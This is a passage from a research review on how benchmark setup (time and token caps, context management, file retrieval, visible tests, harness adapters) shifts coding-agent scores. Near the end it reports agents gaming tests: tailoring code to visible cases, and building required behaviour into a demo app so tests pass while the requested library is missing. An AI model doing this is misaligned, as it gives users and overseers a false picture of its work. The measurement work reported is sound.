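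Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0. The maintainers first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they expected agents to need. They then chose lower settings that did not affect the final scores. With the resulting eight-hour limit, the best models rarely or never run out of time. Because a change in resources can change scores, the maintainers require new runs after any such change and give it a new major version number. This is one reason the release became 4.0 instead of 3.1.

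However, calibration has to cover every limit. Most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals by the model and responses that exceed the output cap. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes reached the output cap or the time limit. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that raises the cap to 128,000 tokens, which they say might help. Sonnet's score may therefore be slightly too low, even though the time limit is generous for most other models.

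Evaluators can calibrate an output cap in much the same way. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends raising the cap on a separate sample of tasks until almost no responses are cut off and the score stops improving. Published results should then include the cap, the distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap, and the conditions that end a response. The right cap depends on the model, the tasks, the prompt format and whether the model reasons before answering, so a cap that was high enough for one model may be too low for its successor.

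### When efficiency is part of the test

A time limit can be part of what a benchmark is meant to test. *TML-Bench* deliberately gives its agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds, because producing a quick first version and improving it over time are different abilities. An agent that has nothing to submit after four minutes has failed to produce a quick first version, even if it would have done well with 20 minutes. Reporting results for all three limits shows both abilities.

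A limit is an artefact when evaluators use the score to support a claim that has nothing to do with the limit. A correct patch that was ready after 21 minutes disproves the claim that a model cannot repair a certain kind of fault, but the same run is a real failure if the claim is that a product fixes faults within 20 minutes. It is harder to classify a failure when the model could have met the limit but did not know about it, as with Gemini's 50 tool calls. An agent should arguably avoid unnecessary work without a reminder, but a human programmer would normally know the deadline.

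Pass rates under wall-clock limits also depend on factors other than the model's efficiency. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its servers responded more slowly when they were busy, although it had not measured this formally. A company that tests its own model can reserve machines for the tests, while outside evaluators usually can't. Limits on tokens or steps avoid this problem because they do not depend on server speed.

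Token limits can still mislead if evaluators apply them after the runs are finished. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in which the model had passed about 83% of the tasks in all three harnesses, and counted every run with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. The pass rates dropped to 53.5% for Claude Code, 49.2% for OpenCode and 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent. This order reflects how many tokens the model usually wrote in each harness. The model had no reason to save tokens in those runs, so the figures do not show how well it would have done if it had known the limit from the start.

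## Controlled experiments on what the model is shown

A model can stay within every limit on length and time and still fail because it never received the faulty lines. Either the harness or the model has to decide what goes into the context for each call. In the `kernS` task, one of them first has to find which of SymPy's roughly 1,700 files defines the function. The harness then arranges the task, the code and any earlier steps, usually in order of arrival for an agent. If a test prints thousands of lines, the harness may keep only the beginning and end of the output. When the conversation gets too long, the harness may replace old steps with a summary.

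Any of these choices can remove a line the model needs. Keeping everything is also risky, because a simple harness ends the run when the conversation exceeds the context window (a context overflow).

### Choosing the files in advance

In the first SWE-bench experiments, from 2023, Jimenez and colleagues selected files with BM25, a search program that ranks files by the words they share with the bug report and gives rare words more weight. They added the highest-ranked files to the prompt until it reached a token limit. In a second condition, which they called "oracle" retrieval, the prompt contained the files that the official fix edits.

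Claude 2 solved 45 of the 2,294 tasks (1.96%) with the BM25 files and 110 (4.80%) with the oracle files. When it saw only the lines to be edited in the oracle files and 15 lines on either side, it solved 136 (5.93%). BM25 retrieval therefore more than halved the number of tasks Claude 2 solved. But it still failed about 95% of the tasks when it had the right files, so retrieval was not the main reason for the low score. The patch format was another obstacle, since the grader could apply only 63% of Claude 2's patches in the oracle condition.

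When Jimenez and colleagues raised the BM25 limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens to fit more files in the prompt, the share of tasks with all the right files included rose from 26% to 46%, but Claude 2's pass rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. They concluded that the model had trouble locating the faulty code among so much other code. They also cite earlier evidence that the position of relevant text in a prompt matters, but they did not vary the order of the files separately, so their results do not show how much ordering contributed.

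Retrieval hurt one of their own models, SWE-Llama 13B, even more. It solved 3.97% of the tasks with oracle files but only 0.70% with BM25 files. A model can do much worse with a kind of context it wasn't trained on, and they had trained this one on prompts in which every file needed an edit, while most of the BM25 files should have stayed unchanged.

*LongCodeBench* (2025) concludes that SWE-bench scores with BM25 measure the model and the retrieval program together. Its prompts always include the files that need editing, along with randomly chosen files as distractions. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark on making code run faster, provides both BM25 and oracle files, so evaluators can measure how much retrieval lowers scores.

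### Lewis's experiment with a very small window

Most current agents search for files themselves, but the files they open and the logs they produce then pile up in the conversation. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two configurations of one harness with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The window was only 20,480 tokens, and each attempt had a limit of 480 seconds. In the control configuration, the model received the full conversation at every step, and an overflow ended the run. The other configuration made several changes at once:

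- Once the prompt filled half the window, the harness shortened old tool results. The newest four stayed complete, while older ones kept only their beginning and end. The permitted length halved as the age of a result doubled.
- A detector looked for stalled work, such as a repeated failing command or repeated reading without an edit, and the harness then told the model to try something else.
- A few safeguards corrected the form of test commands, blocked forbidden commands and kept long installation logs out of the conversation.

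The model solved 43 tasks in the control configuration and 72 in the new one. It solved 34 tasks only in the new configuration and 5 only in the control. Lewis ran each configuration once, but chance would very rarely produce so uneven a split (p < 0.0001). The increase was no longer significant when Lewis compared repositories instead of tasks and corrected for multiple tests. But SWE-bench covers only 12 repositories, so a test at that level can easily miss a real effect.

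The comparison with larger windows suggests that the improvement came mainly from the shortening, though the experiment does not show this directly. With 43,008 tokens, the new configuration's lead fell to 87 tasks against 76, and with 262,144 tokens it disappeared, at 101 against 102. If the stall detector or the safeguards had helped much on their own, some of the lead should have remained in the largest window. However, Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, so other differences may have affected the comparison.

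Shortening old results recovered only about half of the tasks lost to the small window, bringing the total to 72, still well below 102. It also took 6,517 model calls, compared with 3,280 for the control, largely because its runs continued after the control runs had overflowed.

The same configuration helped other models with a 20,480-token window, without retuning. Devstral went from 22 to 53 solved tasks and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54. Nemotron's rise from 16 to 25 could be due to chance (p = 0.06). With a 49,152-token window, an earlier version of the configuration helped Qwen3.6 solve 72 of 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks that require a lot of reading, up from 31.

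### Five strategies and four window sizes

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied context management while keeping the rest of the harness fixed. The study ran three Nemotron-3 models and Mistral-Medium-3.5 on SWE-bench Verified and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Five context-management strategies and four window sizes, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, account for 160 of its 176 settings. The other 16 concern planning and tools.

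In the most complete strategy, the harness does the following after each step:

1. It adds the model's latest reasoning, its command and the output to the history.
2. If the model has asked for an old output that the harness removed earlier, the harness copies it back into the history.
3. It protects the system prompt, the task description and the most recent steps from any change. The recent steps may take up about 30% of the usable window, and at least two always stay.
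4. If the history has reached 60% of the usable window, the harness moves bulky tool outputs from the unprotected middle into outside storage. In place of each one, it leaves a short note giving the output's length and how to get it back.
5. If the history still fills at least 85% of the window, the same model summarises the oldest steps in the middle in a separate call. The summary has fixed headings, including the goal, the files touched, the errors met and the next step.

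Three other strategies use parts of this procedure: notes without stored originals, notes with stored originals, or summaries alone. All three apply only at the 85% threshold. In the fifth strategy, the harness does nothing, and an overflow ends the run.

The table shows pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, first with no context management and then with the complete strategy.

| Window (tokens) | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral 128B |
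|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9.4% → 21.2% | 11.4% → 42.2% | 6.4% → 55.6% | 12.6% → 63.8% |
| 64,000 | 20.8% → 25.8% | 34.0% → 41.8% | 29.4% → 63.4% | 52.8% → 66.0% |
| 96,000 | 24.0% → 24.8% | 39.6% → 43.4% | 51.0% → 66.8% | 66.2% → 68.6% |
| 128,000 | 24.8% → 25.2% | 40.2% → 44.0% | 59.8% → 65.8% | 67.4% → 68.6% |

With a 32,000-token window and no context management, the largest Nemotron model scored lower than the smallest, although it scored more than twice as high with 128,000 tokens. Testing both models only in the first setup would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order. An overflow that ends the run early probably lowers the larger model's score more because that model tends to take more steps (a median of 70 against 39 at 128,000 tokens).

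The average gain from managing context, across the four models and four management strategies, shrank from 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens to 15.9, 5.5 and finally 2.7 points at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, it fell from 9.5 to 2.8 points. The share of unmanaged SWE-bench runs that overflowed also fell, from 78.7% in the smallest window to 8.7% in the largest, while no managed runs overflowed at any size. Run records also support overflow as the main cause. Most unmanaged runs in the smallest window ended while the model was still looking for the relevant code, whereas managed runs continued long enough for the model to edit and test it.

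Which strategy the model used mattered much less than whether it used one. In the smallest window, the 550B model scored between 51.4% and 58.4% with the four managed strategies. Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the gain of 45 points or more from using a strategy is not.

Storing the original outputs brought no clear benefit, because the models rarely retrieved them. In more than half of the settings that stored the originals, no model call retrieved any. Notes with stored originals did better than notes alone in 15 of 32 comparisons and worse in 14.

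### Would the overflowed runs have passed?

As with other limits, a run that overflowed its context window might have failed even with more room. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B with a window of about 131,000 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which has no context management. The model overflowed the window on 11 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks and 18 of the other 447. Claude Code and OpenCode, which summarise or remove old steps, each had at most one overflow on either set of tasks.

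But the same model passed only 3 of those 11 tasks and 6 of the 18 in either of the other two harnesses. Passing those nine tasks as well would have raised mini-SWE-agent's pass rate by 6.7 points on the hard tasks and 1.3 on the rest. Most overflows therefore occurred on tasks that the model would probably have failed anyway. This is an estimate, because the other harnesses differ in more than context management and a single failed attempt does not show that the model cannot solve a task.

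Window size explains most of the difference between these results and the large gains that Fan and colleagues measured. Dividing their average gain by the overflow rate gives a rough estimate of the share of overflowed runs that would have passed with better management. On SWE-bench Verified, this is about 45% in the 32,000-token window and 31% in the 128,000-token window. Liu and Han's nine tasks out of 29 also come to 31%, in a window of nearly the same size as the larger one. The calculation assumes that management only helps runs that would have overflowed, but the agreement suggests that the two studies describe the same effect.

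A small context window ends runs on ordinary tasks that the model could have finished, while a large one mostly ends long runs on difficult tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where the models solve fewer tasks to begin with, the estimated shares are only 16% and 23%. The overflow rate, like the crash rate in Anthropic's memory experiment, is therefore a poor estimate of how many solvable tasks the model fails because of the setup.

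Even a few recovered tasks can matter in a small comparison. On the 43 hard tasks that Liu and Han could score in both harnesses, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 7.0 points in the first run. Excluding the tasks on which either harness overflowed reduced the lead to zero. With so few tasks, the lead could also be due to chance.

### Evaluations with wide windows

The largest context windows now hold about a million tokens, but most coding runs use only a small part of them. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in mini-SWE-agent without removing anything from the history. On SWE-bench Verified, the longest prompt in a typical run was about 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although a few runs went far beyond 100,000.

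They then made the harness summarise the conversation and start afresh whenever the conversation approached a limit of 48,000, 32,000, 24,000 or 16,000 tokens. The table gives the range of scores across these four limits.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, summaries | GPT-5.6 Sol, full history | GPT-5.6 Sol, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 68.8–74.8% | 84.4% | 84.6–88.8% |
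| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.3% | 64.3–68.0% | 79.3% | 77.7–80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 48.3–52.8% | 87.6% | 85.4–88.8% |

The higher scores with summaries are weak evidence of an improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores differed by up to 6 points between identical runs, and the best of four scores tends to exceed a single baseline by chance. The results do show that a short context doesn't have to lower scores much. Even when the harness started a new conversation after every command, Opus scored 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4%.

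The largest Nemotron model, by contrast, scored 10 points lower with the complete strategy in a 32,000-token window than in a 128,000-token one. Stronger models may write better summaries, or the instructions for the summaries may matter. Belcak and colleagues found that the best summaries covered the run unevenly. They repeated the task almost word for word, stated what the agent was doing and planned to do next, and listed the conditions for finishing and anything else it would need later.

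A summary can still lose something important. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin many times and later needs the result of one particular toss. They suggest the harness could keep every message and give the agent a tool to look up old ones. That would work in principle, but the models Fan and colleagues tested rarely used such a tool.

These experiments suggest that poor context management usually lowers scores by a few points at most in evaluations with windows of 128,000 tokens or more. But the effect varies between models. The 550B Nemotron model gained 5.4 to 7.6 points from the four strategies even at 128,000 tokens, and all four gains were statistically significant. Evaluators therefore need to count overflows separately for each model.

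Fewer than 1% of tasks in Lewis's experiments reached the context window's limit of 262,144 tokens, yet Qwen3.6 failed about two-thirds of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in both configurations. Most of these failures must therefore have had a cause other than overflow.

Irrelevant text, which seems to have distracted Claude 2 in 2023, can still distract a model with a large context window. Belcak and colleagues found signs that too much text can still be a problem for newer models, mostly with ordinary documents rather than code. On seven long-input benchmarks, they compared putting the whole input into the prompt with letting the model use commands to read selected parts. Selective reading changed GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by +1.0 to +30.9 points and Opus's by −0.4 to +40.0. Some documents were longer than Opus's window, so part of its gain may come from avoiding overflow.

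### When finding the files is part of the task

Whether a failure to find the right file counts against the model depends on what chose the files. In the BM25 experiments, a separate program chose them, and Claude 2 could not request others. If the score was meant to measure the model's ability to repair code, a missing file was an artefact of the setup. When an agent has working search tools and enough room in its context window, a failed search does count against the model, because finding the fault is a large part of repairing an unfamiliar repository.

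A model given the oracle files does not have to find which files to change. Jimenez and colleagues call this condition less realistic, since an engineer may not know in advance which files those are. It suits the narrower question of whether a model can repair code once somebody has located the fault, though the oracle files may leave out other code that the model needs to understand.

For weaker agents, finding the right code can be the main obstacle. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the failed SWE-bench runs and identify the first stage that went wrong. With the complete strategy and a 128,000-token window, the 30B Nemotron model failed to find the right file in 56.3% of its failed runs, or about 210 of the 500 tasks. The 550B model did so in 16.4% of its failed runs, or about 28 tasks. Its most common failure was to find the right lines and then write a faulty repair. Both models had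 the same search tools and the same strategy for managing context, so much of the difference probably comes from how well they find relevant code.

The tools also affect how well a model finds the right file. When Fan and colleagues left Mistral with only a command line, the share of its failures that began with the wrong file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. Running the same tasks with oracle files would help separate the ability to find the file from the ability to write the repair. If a failed task then passes more often than in a plain rerun, the model can probably write the repair, and its difficulty was with the search or the search tools.

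## Controlled experiments on which tests the model can see and run

A model can see the right file and still not know exactly what the repaired code should do. A test can supply this information because it pairs an input with the result the task's author wanted. If the model can also run the test, it can check whether its program produces that result.

Suppose a model has to write a function `second_largest(numbers)` that "returns the second largest number in a list". For the list [5, 5, 3], the answer could be 5, the second number in descending order, or 3, the second largest distinct value. The grader's test passes only if the function returns 3.

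| Condition | What the model receives | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | Only the description | The model sorts the list and returns 5, which is reasonable but fails |
| Example tests in the prompt | Some inputs with their expected results | The example [5, 5, 3] → 3 settles the question, but [1, 2, 3] → 2 does not |
| Tests the model can run | The results of running its own code | The model finds that it returned 5 instead of 3 and removes duplicates |
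| Grading tests made visible | Every check that determines the score | The model writes the right function, or one that works only for the tested lists |

Real tasks can be just as ambiguous. Dan and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which agents reported an application's name as `Sample.app`, which was a sensible reading of the instructions, but the hidden test expected `Sample`.

### Using tests to choose among finished programs

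Tests can raise a score even if the model never receives the results. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers drew 1,000 programs from Codex for each APPS problem and kept only those that passed the three examples in the problem's description. Picking one of the remaining programs for each problem solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, compared with 4.1% when picking without tests. At least one of the 1,000 programs was correct on 25.0% of these problems, so filtering with the examples achieved almost 90% of the possible gain. In the HumanEval experiment with Codex-S, choosing programs by their log-probability achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain.

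*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) used the same method on a much larger scale. AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, generated up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. It discarded programs that failed the example tests. Fewer than 1% passed, but this still left thousands, so the system grouped programs that behaved alike on further inputs and chose its submissions from the groups. It solved 34.2% of the problems in one set. Without filtering, generating more programs did not improve the results.

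Example tests are better for rejecting wrong programs than for identifying correct ones. AlphaCode's largest model wrote at least one program that passed the example tests for 92% of the problems, but the system solved far fewer.

### Tests in the prompt

In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) put tests in the prompt but gave the models no way to run them. Five models wrote solutions to 148 difficult Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The table shows pass@1.

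| Model | No tests | Half the grading tests | All grading tests | All tests, with an instruction not to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3% | 41.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6% | 29.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Showing all the tests more than doubled every model's pass rate. Showing half of them produced 60% to 64% of that gain, even though programs still had to pass the hidden half. Code that merely returned the expected results for the visible tests would usually have failed, so the models must have learned something more general from the tests, such as the type of value to return. The tests could add a lot of information because the researchers used the shorter of two available task descriptions. The rest of the gain is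 harder to interpret because, when all the tests were visible, there were no hidden ones to rule out code that merely returned the expected results.

Telling the models not to use the tests had almost no effect on the scores. An evaluator who accidentally leaves grading tests in the prompt therefore can't rely on telling the model to ignore them.

### Supplying the grading tests to a repair agent

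Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, gave a coding system the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides. TDFlow divides the work between several agents:

1. The harness runs the tests and collects the error messages.
2. One agent reads the issue, the failing tests, the errors and the code, and proposes a patch.
3. The harness applies the patch and runs the tests again.
4. For each test that still fails, another agent investigates with a debugger and writes a report.
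5. The first agent uses the reports to propose a new patch, for up to ten rounds.

With the human-written tests, and using GPT-5 for the repairs, TDFlow solved 94.3% of the 455 SWE-bench Verified tasks it could run, out of 500. Without the debugging agents, it solved 87.2%. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the tests from the issue instead, the full system solved 68.0%.

Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is writing valid tests, which fail before the official fix and pass after it. TDFlow solved 93.3% of the tasks where all the generated tests were valid. But valid tests are probably easier to write for clear, simple issues, which are also easier to repair. The experiment also had no condition without tests. TDFlow cannot correct its tests later, so a wrong test can lead it to a wrong repair, and GPT-5 might have scored above 68.0% without tests.

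A model can still fail many tasks when it can run the grading tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4.1 solved 88.8% of tasks with TDFlow but only 49.0% in the SWE-agent harness, where it could run the same tests.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) included the condition that TDFlow lacked. Its repair agent first wrote a patch without tests, then could revise it up to five times using the results of a fixed test. The figures are averages over three runs.

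| Repair model and benchmark | No tests | Tests by the same model | Tests by GPT-5.6 | Benchmark's fail-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | – | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | – | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% |

Feedback from the benchmark's own tests reduced GPT-5.6's failures by 44% on Verified and 31% on Pro, and Qwen's by 21%. Some of these gains may come from the extra time spent revising. Most failures remained even with feedback from the tests that define the new behaviour, so an unclear description is unlikely to be their only cause.

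### Tests that the model writes itself

Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none, so extra revisions do not help by themselves. Only 22.2% of its tests were valid, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's. The harness accepted any test that failed on the unrepaired code, but a test can also fail because its expected result is wrong. The repair agent may then change a good patch to pass a bad test.

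Tests can also confirm a mistake when a model makes the same one in both its code and its tests. If its function wrongly returns 5 for `second_largest([5, 5, 3])`, its test will probably expect 5 too, and the function will pass. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) measured a related effect in five models. Tests written from both the task description and the code detected 13.2% fewer faults on average than tests written from the description alone.

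Writing the test separately can reduce this influence, but it does not resolve ambiguity in the description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) proves that, in a mathematical model of repeated feedback, ambiguity limits performance however good the feedback is.

A good self-written test can still catch an oversight. In one Django task, the first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument was not empty. A generated test used an empty list, which should have caused an error but didn't, so the agent corrected the condition.

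GPT-5.6's own tests helped much less on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little of a Pro task, since Pro tasks have a median of three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one on Verified. Some hidden tests may also check details the description leaves open, which *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) calls being "overspecified".

Telling a model to write tests, or not to, has little measurable effect on how many tasks it solves. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied this instruction for four models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files unless asked, but wrote them on nearly every task when the prompt asked for them. It solved 359 tasks either way, since asking for tests led it to solve 27 new tasks and fail 27 it had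 solved before. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks when told not to write test files, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 9 fewer. Neither loss was statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, went further. They told agents not to run the project's code and left its dependencies uninstalled. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's current Codex tool with GPT-5.2 on 200 SWE-bench tasks. Pass rates averaged 1.25 percentage points lower under the ban. Claude Code still ran tests a few times, so Lin and colleagues repeated 100 of its tasks with test commands blocked. It solved 63, compared with 67 when it could run anything. None of these differences was statistically significant, though comparisons of 100 tasks can miss a real effect of several points.

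Weak checks help explain why running code made so little difference. Between 81% and 100% of these agents' failed repairs had passed the checks the agents chose to run.

Test output can even lower a model's pass rate. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, solved 31 of the 200 tasks in OpenCode when its instructions allowed one test run, but only 20 when they allowed unlimited runs. With unlimited runs, test output filled much of the model's 65,000-token context window, and the model submitted an empty patch more often.

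### Testing after the last edit

Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on the 642 tasks of SWE-bench Pro V2. Runs in which the model tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, after controlling for harness, programming language and run length. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling them would raise a pass rate of 90% to about 95%.

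This association does not prove that a final test causes success. An agent usually stops editing when a test passes and continues when one fails, so a test after the last edit may be a sign that the agent already had a working repair. Agents that run out of time may also stop before they can test, and some tasks are easier both to test and to solve. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in results, but Dan and colleagues do not list them among the factors they held constant.

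Such associations can also be misleading in other run records. Lin and colleagues found that test runs late in an attempt passed more often than early ones, as expected if the code improves along the way. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that agents ran their own tests an average of 6.45 times on unsolved tasks and 4.82 times on solved ones. Harder tasks probably led to more testing, so this difference does not mean that testing caused the failures.

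To find out whether a final test helps, evaluators would have to require one in randomly chosen runs and compare those runs with the rest. The closest experiments encouraged, discouraged or banned testing, but they did so throughout the run and used other models.

### A clearer task or code fitted to the tests

Visible tests may raise a score by clarifying the task or by letting the model fit its code to those particular tests. Hidden tests help separate the two. In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026), models wrote Python classes with the help of public tests, and the best models passed all the hidden tests for 63–71% of the classes. They typically needed fewer than 0.15 rounds of repair per method. The paper reports a substantial improvement, but its system also wrote the methods one at a time, so the tests may not account for all of it.

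Visible tests can also help when they do not cover the new behaviour. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests for changes to the same project. The tests for each new feature stayed hidden, but leaving the tests for earlier requests in the repository raised the pass rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points. The old tests helped agents avoid breaking existing features and revealed names and conventions that the next task assumed.

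There is also clear evidence that models fit their code to the visible tests. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked models to improve existing agents and found code tailored to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used keywords to match tasks to instructions written for the visible categories, which raised its score by 59.4 points on visible cases and lowered it by 15.1 on hidden ones. *SpecBench* (2026) found on 30 large programming tasks that high scores on visible tests can greatly overstate how well a program meets its full specification.

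Hidden cases may be harder than visible ones, so a gap between the two scores does not by itself establish fitting to the visible cases. *OWE-Bench* (2026) therefore compares the agents' gap with that of a fixed reference design. On a task to design concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 larger on the benchmark's reward scale. About half of this excess was related to building size, which mattered more in the hidden set.

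*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) used a working program as the specification to remove ambiguity. Two coding agents had to rebuild an interactive table from one web framework in another, as a reusable library. Without access to the 222 grading tests, they passed 148 to 189. In the 11 runs where they used the tests, they passed 221 or 222. Even with access, the agents could see only test names and results, so they could not copy expected values.

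Since the working program already defined every behaviour, the gain came from feedback about what was missing or wrong. But in 7 of those 11 runs, the agent put some of the required behaviour directly into the demonstration app that the tests used, and the corresponding library code was unused or missing. In one run, disabling the library's code for resizing columns did not change the score. The feedback improved the table's behaviour but did not ensure that the agent delivered the requested library. The experiment covered only one task, with three runs per agent and condition.

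For an ambiguous task such as `second_largest`, evaluators can add the words "ignore duplicates" instead of showing the model the test. If this raises the pass rate as much as the visible test does, the unclear description probably caused the failures. If only the visible test helps, evaluators can run the resulting functions on new lists, such as [7, 7, 2], where code written only for [5, 5, 3] would fail.

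## Experiments that swap the whole agent harness

The experiments described so far changed one part of the evaluation setup at a time. A complete harness such as Claude Code or OpenCode combines many of those parts. Several research groups have run the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses, and their results seem to conflict.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of up to 24 points between harnesses running the same model, and *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of 39 points for one of its ten models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) measured differences of 0 to 8 points, most of them small enough to be due to chance. Arjmandi found average differences of about one point. Liu and Han found that no harness was consistently best across seven models, and Dan and colleagues found a sizeable difference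 for only one of three models.

| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Runs per pairing | Gap between best and worst harness, by model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 models, 7 harnesses | 350 | 3 | 10.2, 10.2 and 24.3 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 models, 7 harnesses | 274 | 1 | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for one |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 harnesses | 50 | 1 | 2 and 8 |
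| Arjmandi | 2 models, 2 harnesses each | 80 | 2 | 1.25 for both |
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | 7 models, 3 harnesses | 45 | 1 to 3 | up to 14 |
| Liu and Han, other tasks | 4 models, 3 harnesses | 391 to 445 | 1 or 2 | 1.8 to 9.2 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 harnesses | 642 | 1 | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 |

The figures from Yao and colleagues are points on a partial-credit scale, and only one of their six task categories is software engineering. Earlier versions of two of these papers had different figures, which other work still cites. Liu and Han, for example, cite *Claw-SWE-Bench* for a span of 27.4 points across five harnesses and *Harness-Bench* for a span of 23.8 points across six.

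### A harness with a poor connection to the benchmark

The largest effect comes from an experiment that kept the same harness, OpenClaw, and changed its adapter, the code that passes it the task and collects its answer. OpenClaw needs an adapter because it is a general-purpose assistant that was not built for SWE-bench. Zheng and colleagues ran it with the model GLM 5.1 and two adapters on 350 GitHub issues. With the bare adapter, the model had to write out its patch as text. With the full adapter, the model edited the files with tools, and the benchmark's software then produced the patch from the changed files.

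The average pass rate over three runs was 19.3% with the bare adapter and 71.2% with the full one. (The earlier version of the paper had 19.1% and 73.4%.) The grader could not apply 69.1% of the patches from the bare adapter, because a wrong line number or a missing final line break makes a patch unusable. With the full adapter, fewer than 1.5% failed in this way.

The bare adapter passed 62% of the tasks that had no such failure, so it would have scored about 62% overall if the unusable patches had contained equally good repairs. Unusable patches therefore probably explain about 43 of the 52 points. The score of 19.3% is weak evidence of how well GLM 5.1 repairs code or how good a harness OpenClaw is. An evaluator who compared OpenClaw through the bare adapter with a properly connected rival could have reported a 50-point lead for the rival.

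Smaller connection faults also occur in careful comparisons. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails when evaluators block the network, so Liu and Han installed it in advance. Dan and colleagues had to repair some task containers before OpenCode and another harness, Pi, would install. Both harnesses also supplied a version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with the harness's version, and the grader then crashed. Five of these trials used the model Kimi K3 in Pi, where it solved 11 fewer tasks than in OpenCode, so the crashes can explain at most five of those 11 tasks.

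### Which harnesses the experiment includes

Zheng and colleagues still found large gaps when all seven harnesses had full adapters. Chance cannot explain a 24-point gap. Even if each run passed or failed each task by coin toss, the difference between two three-run averages on 350 tasks would have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points.

Much of the gap comes from GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, a version of GenericAgent that another model modified automatically. GenericAgent scored lowest with all three models, and Meta-Harness always scored second lowest. Without these two, the gaps shrink to 4.4 points for GLM 5.1, 10.3 for Qwen 3.6-flash and 5.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GenericAgent is designed to save tokens, which may partly explain its lower scores. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it cost $12 for all 350 tasks, while the five unrelated harnesses each cost between $36 and $99.

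*Harness-Bench* reports a similar pattern. Averaged over all models and tasks, five of its seven harnesses scored between 65.3 and 66.3, while Goose scored 62.0 and Nanobot 59.7. Without Goose and Nanobot, the gap for Qwen3.8-27B, originally the largest of any model, falls from 39.2 to 6.8 points, and the gaps for the other nine models range from under 1 point to 9.5. Claude Code and OpenCode, two of the three harnesses that Liu and Han tested, are among the five with nearly equal averages, so the two studies agree more closely than they appear to from their headline figures.

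Comparing the best and worst of seven harnesses also exaggerates random variation. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points, at which the best and worst of seven identical runs would differ by about 4 points on average. Yao and colleagues ran each pairing of model and harness only once, so chance could explain much of a 5-point gap in their results but not much of a 39-point gap.

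### The rerun as a yardstick

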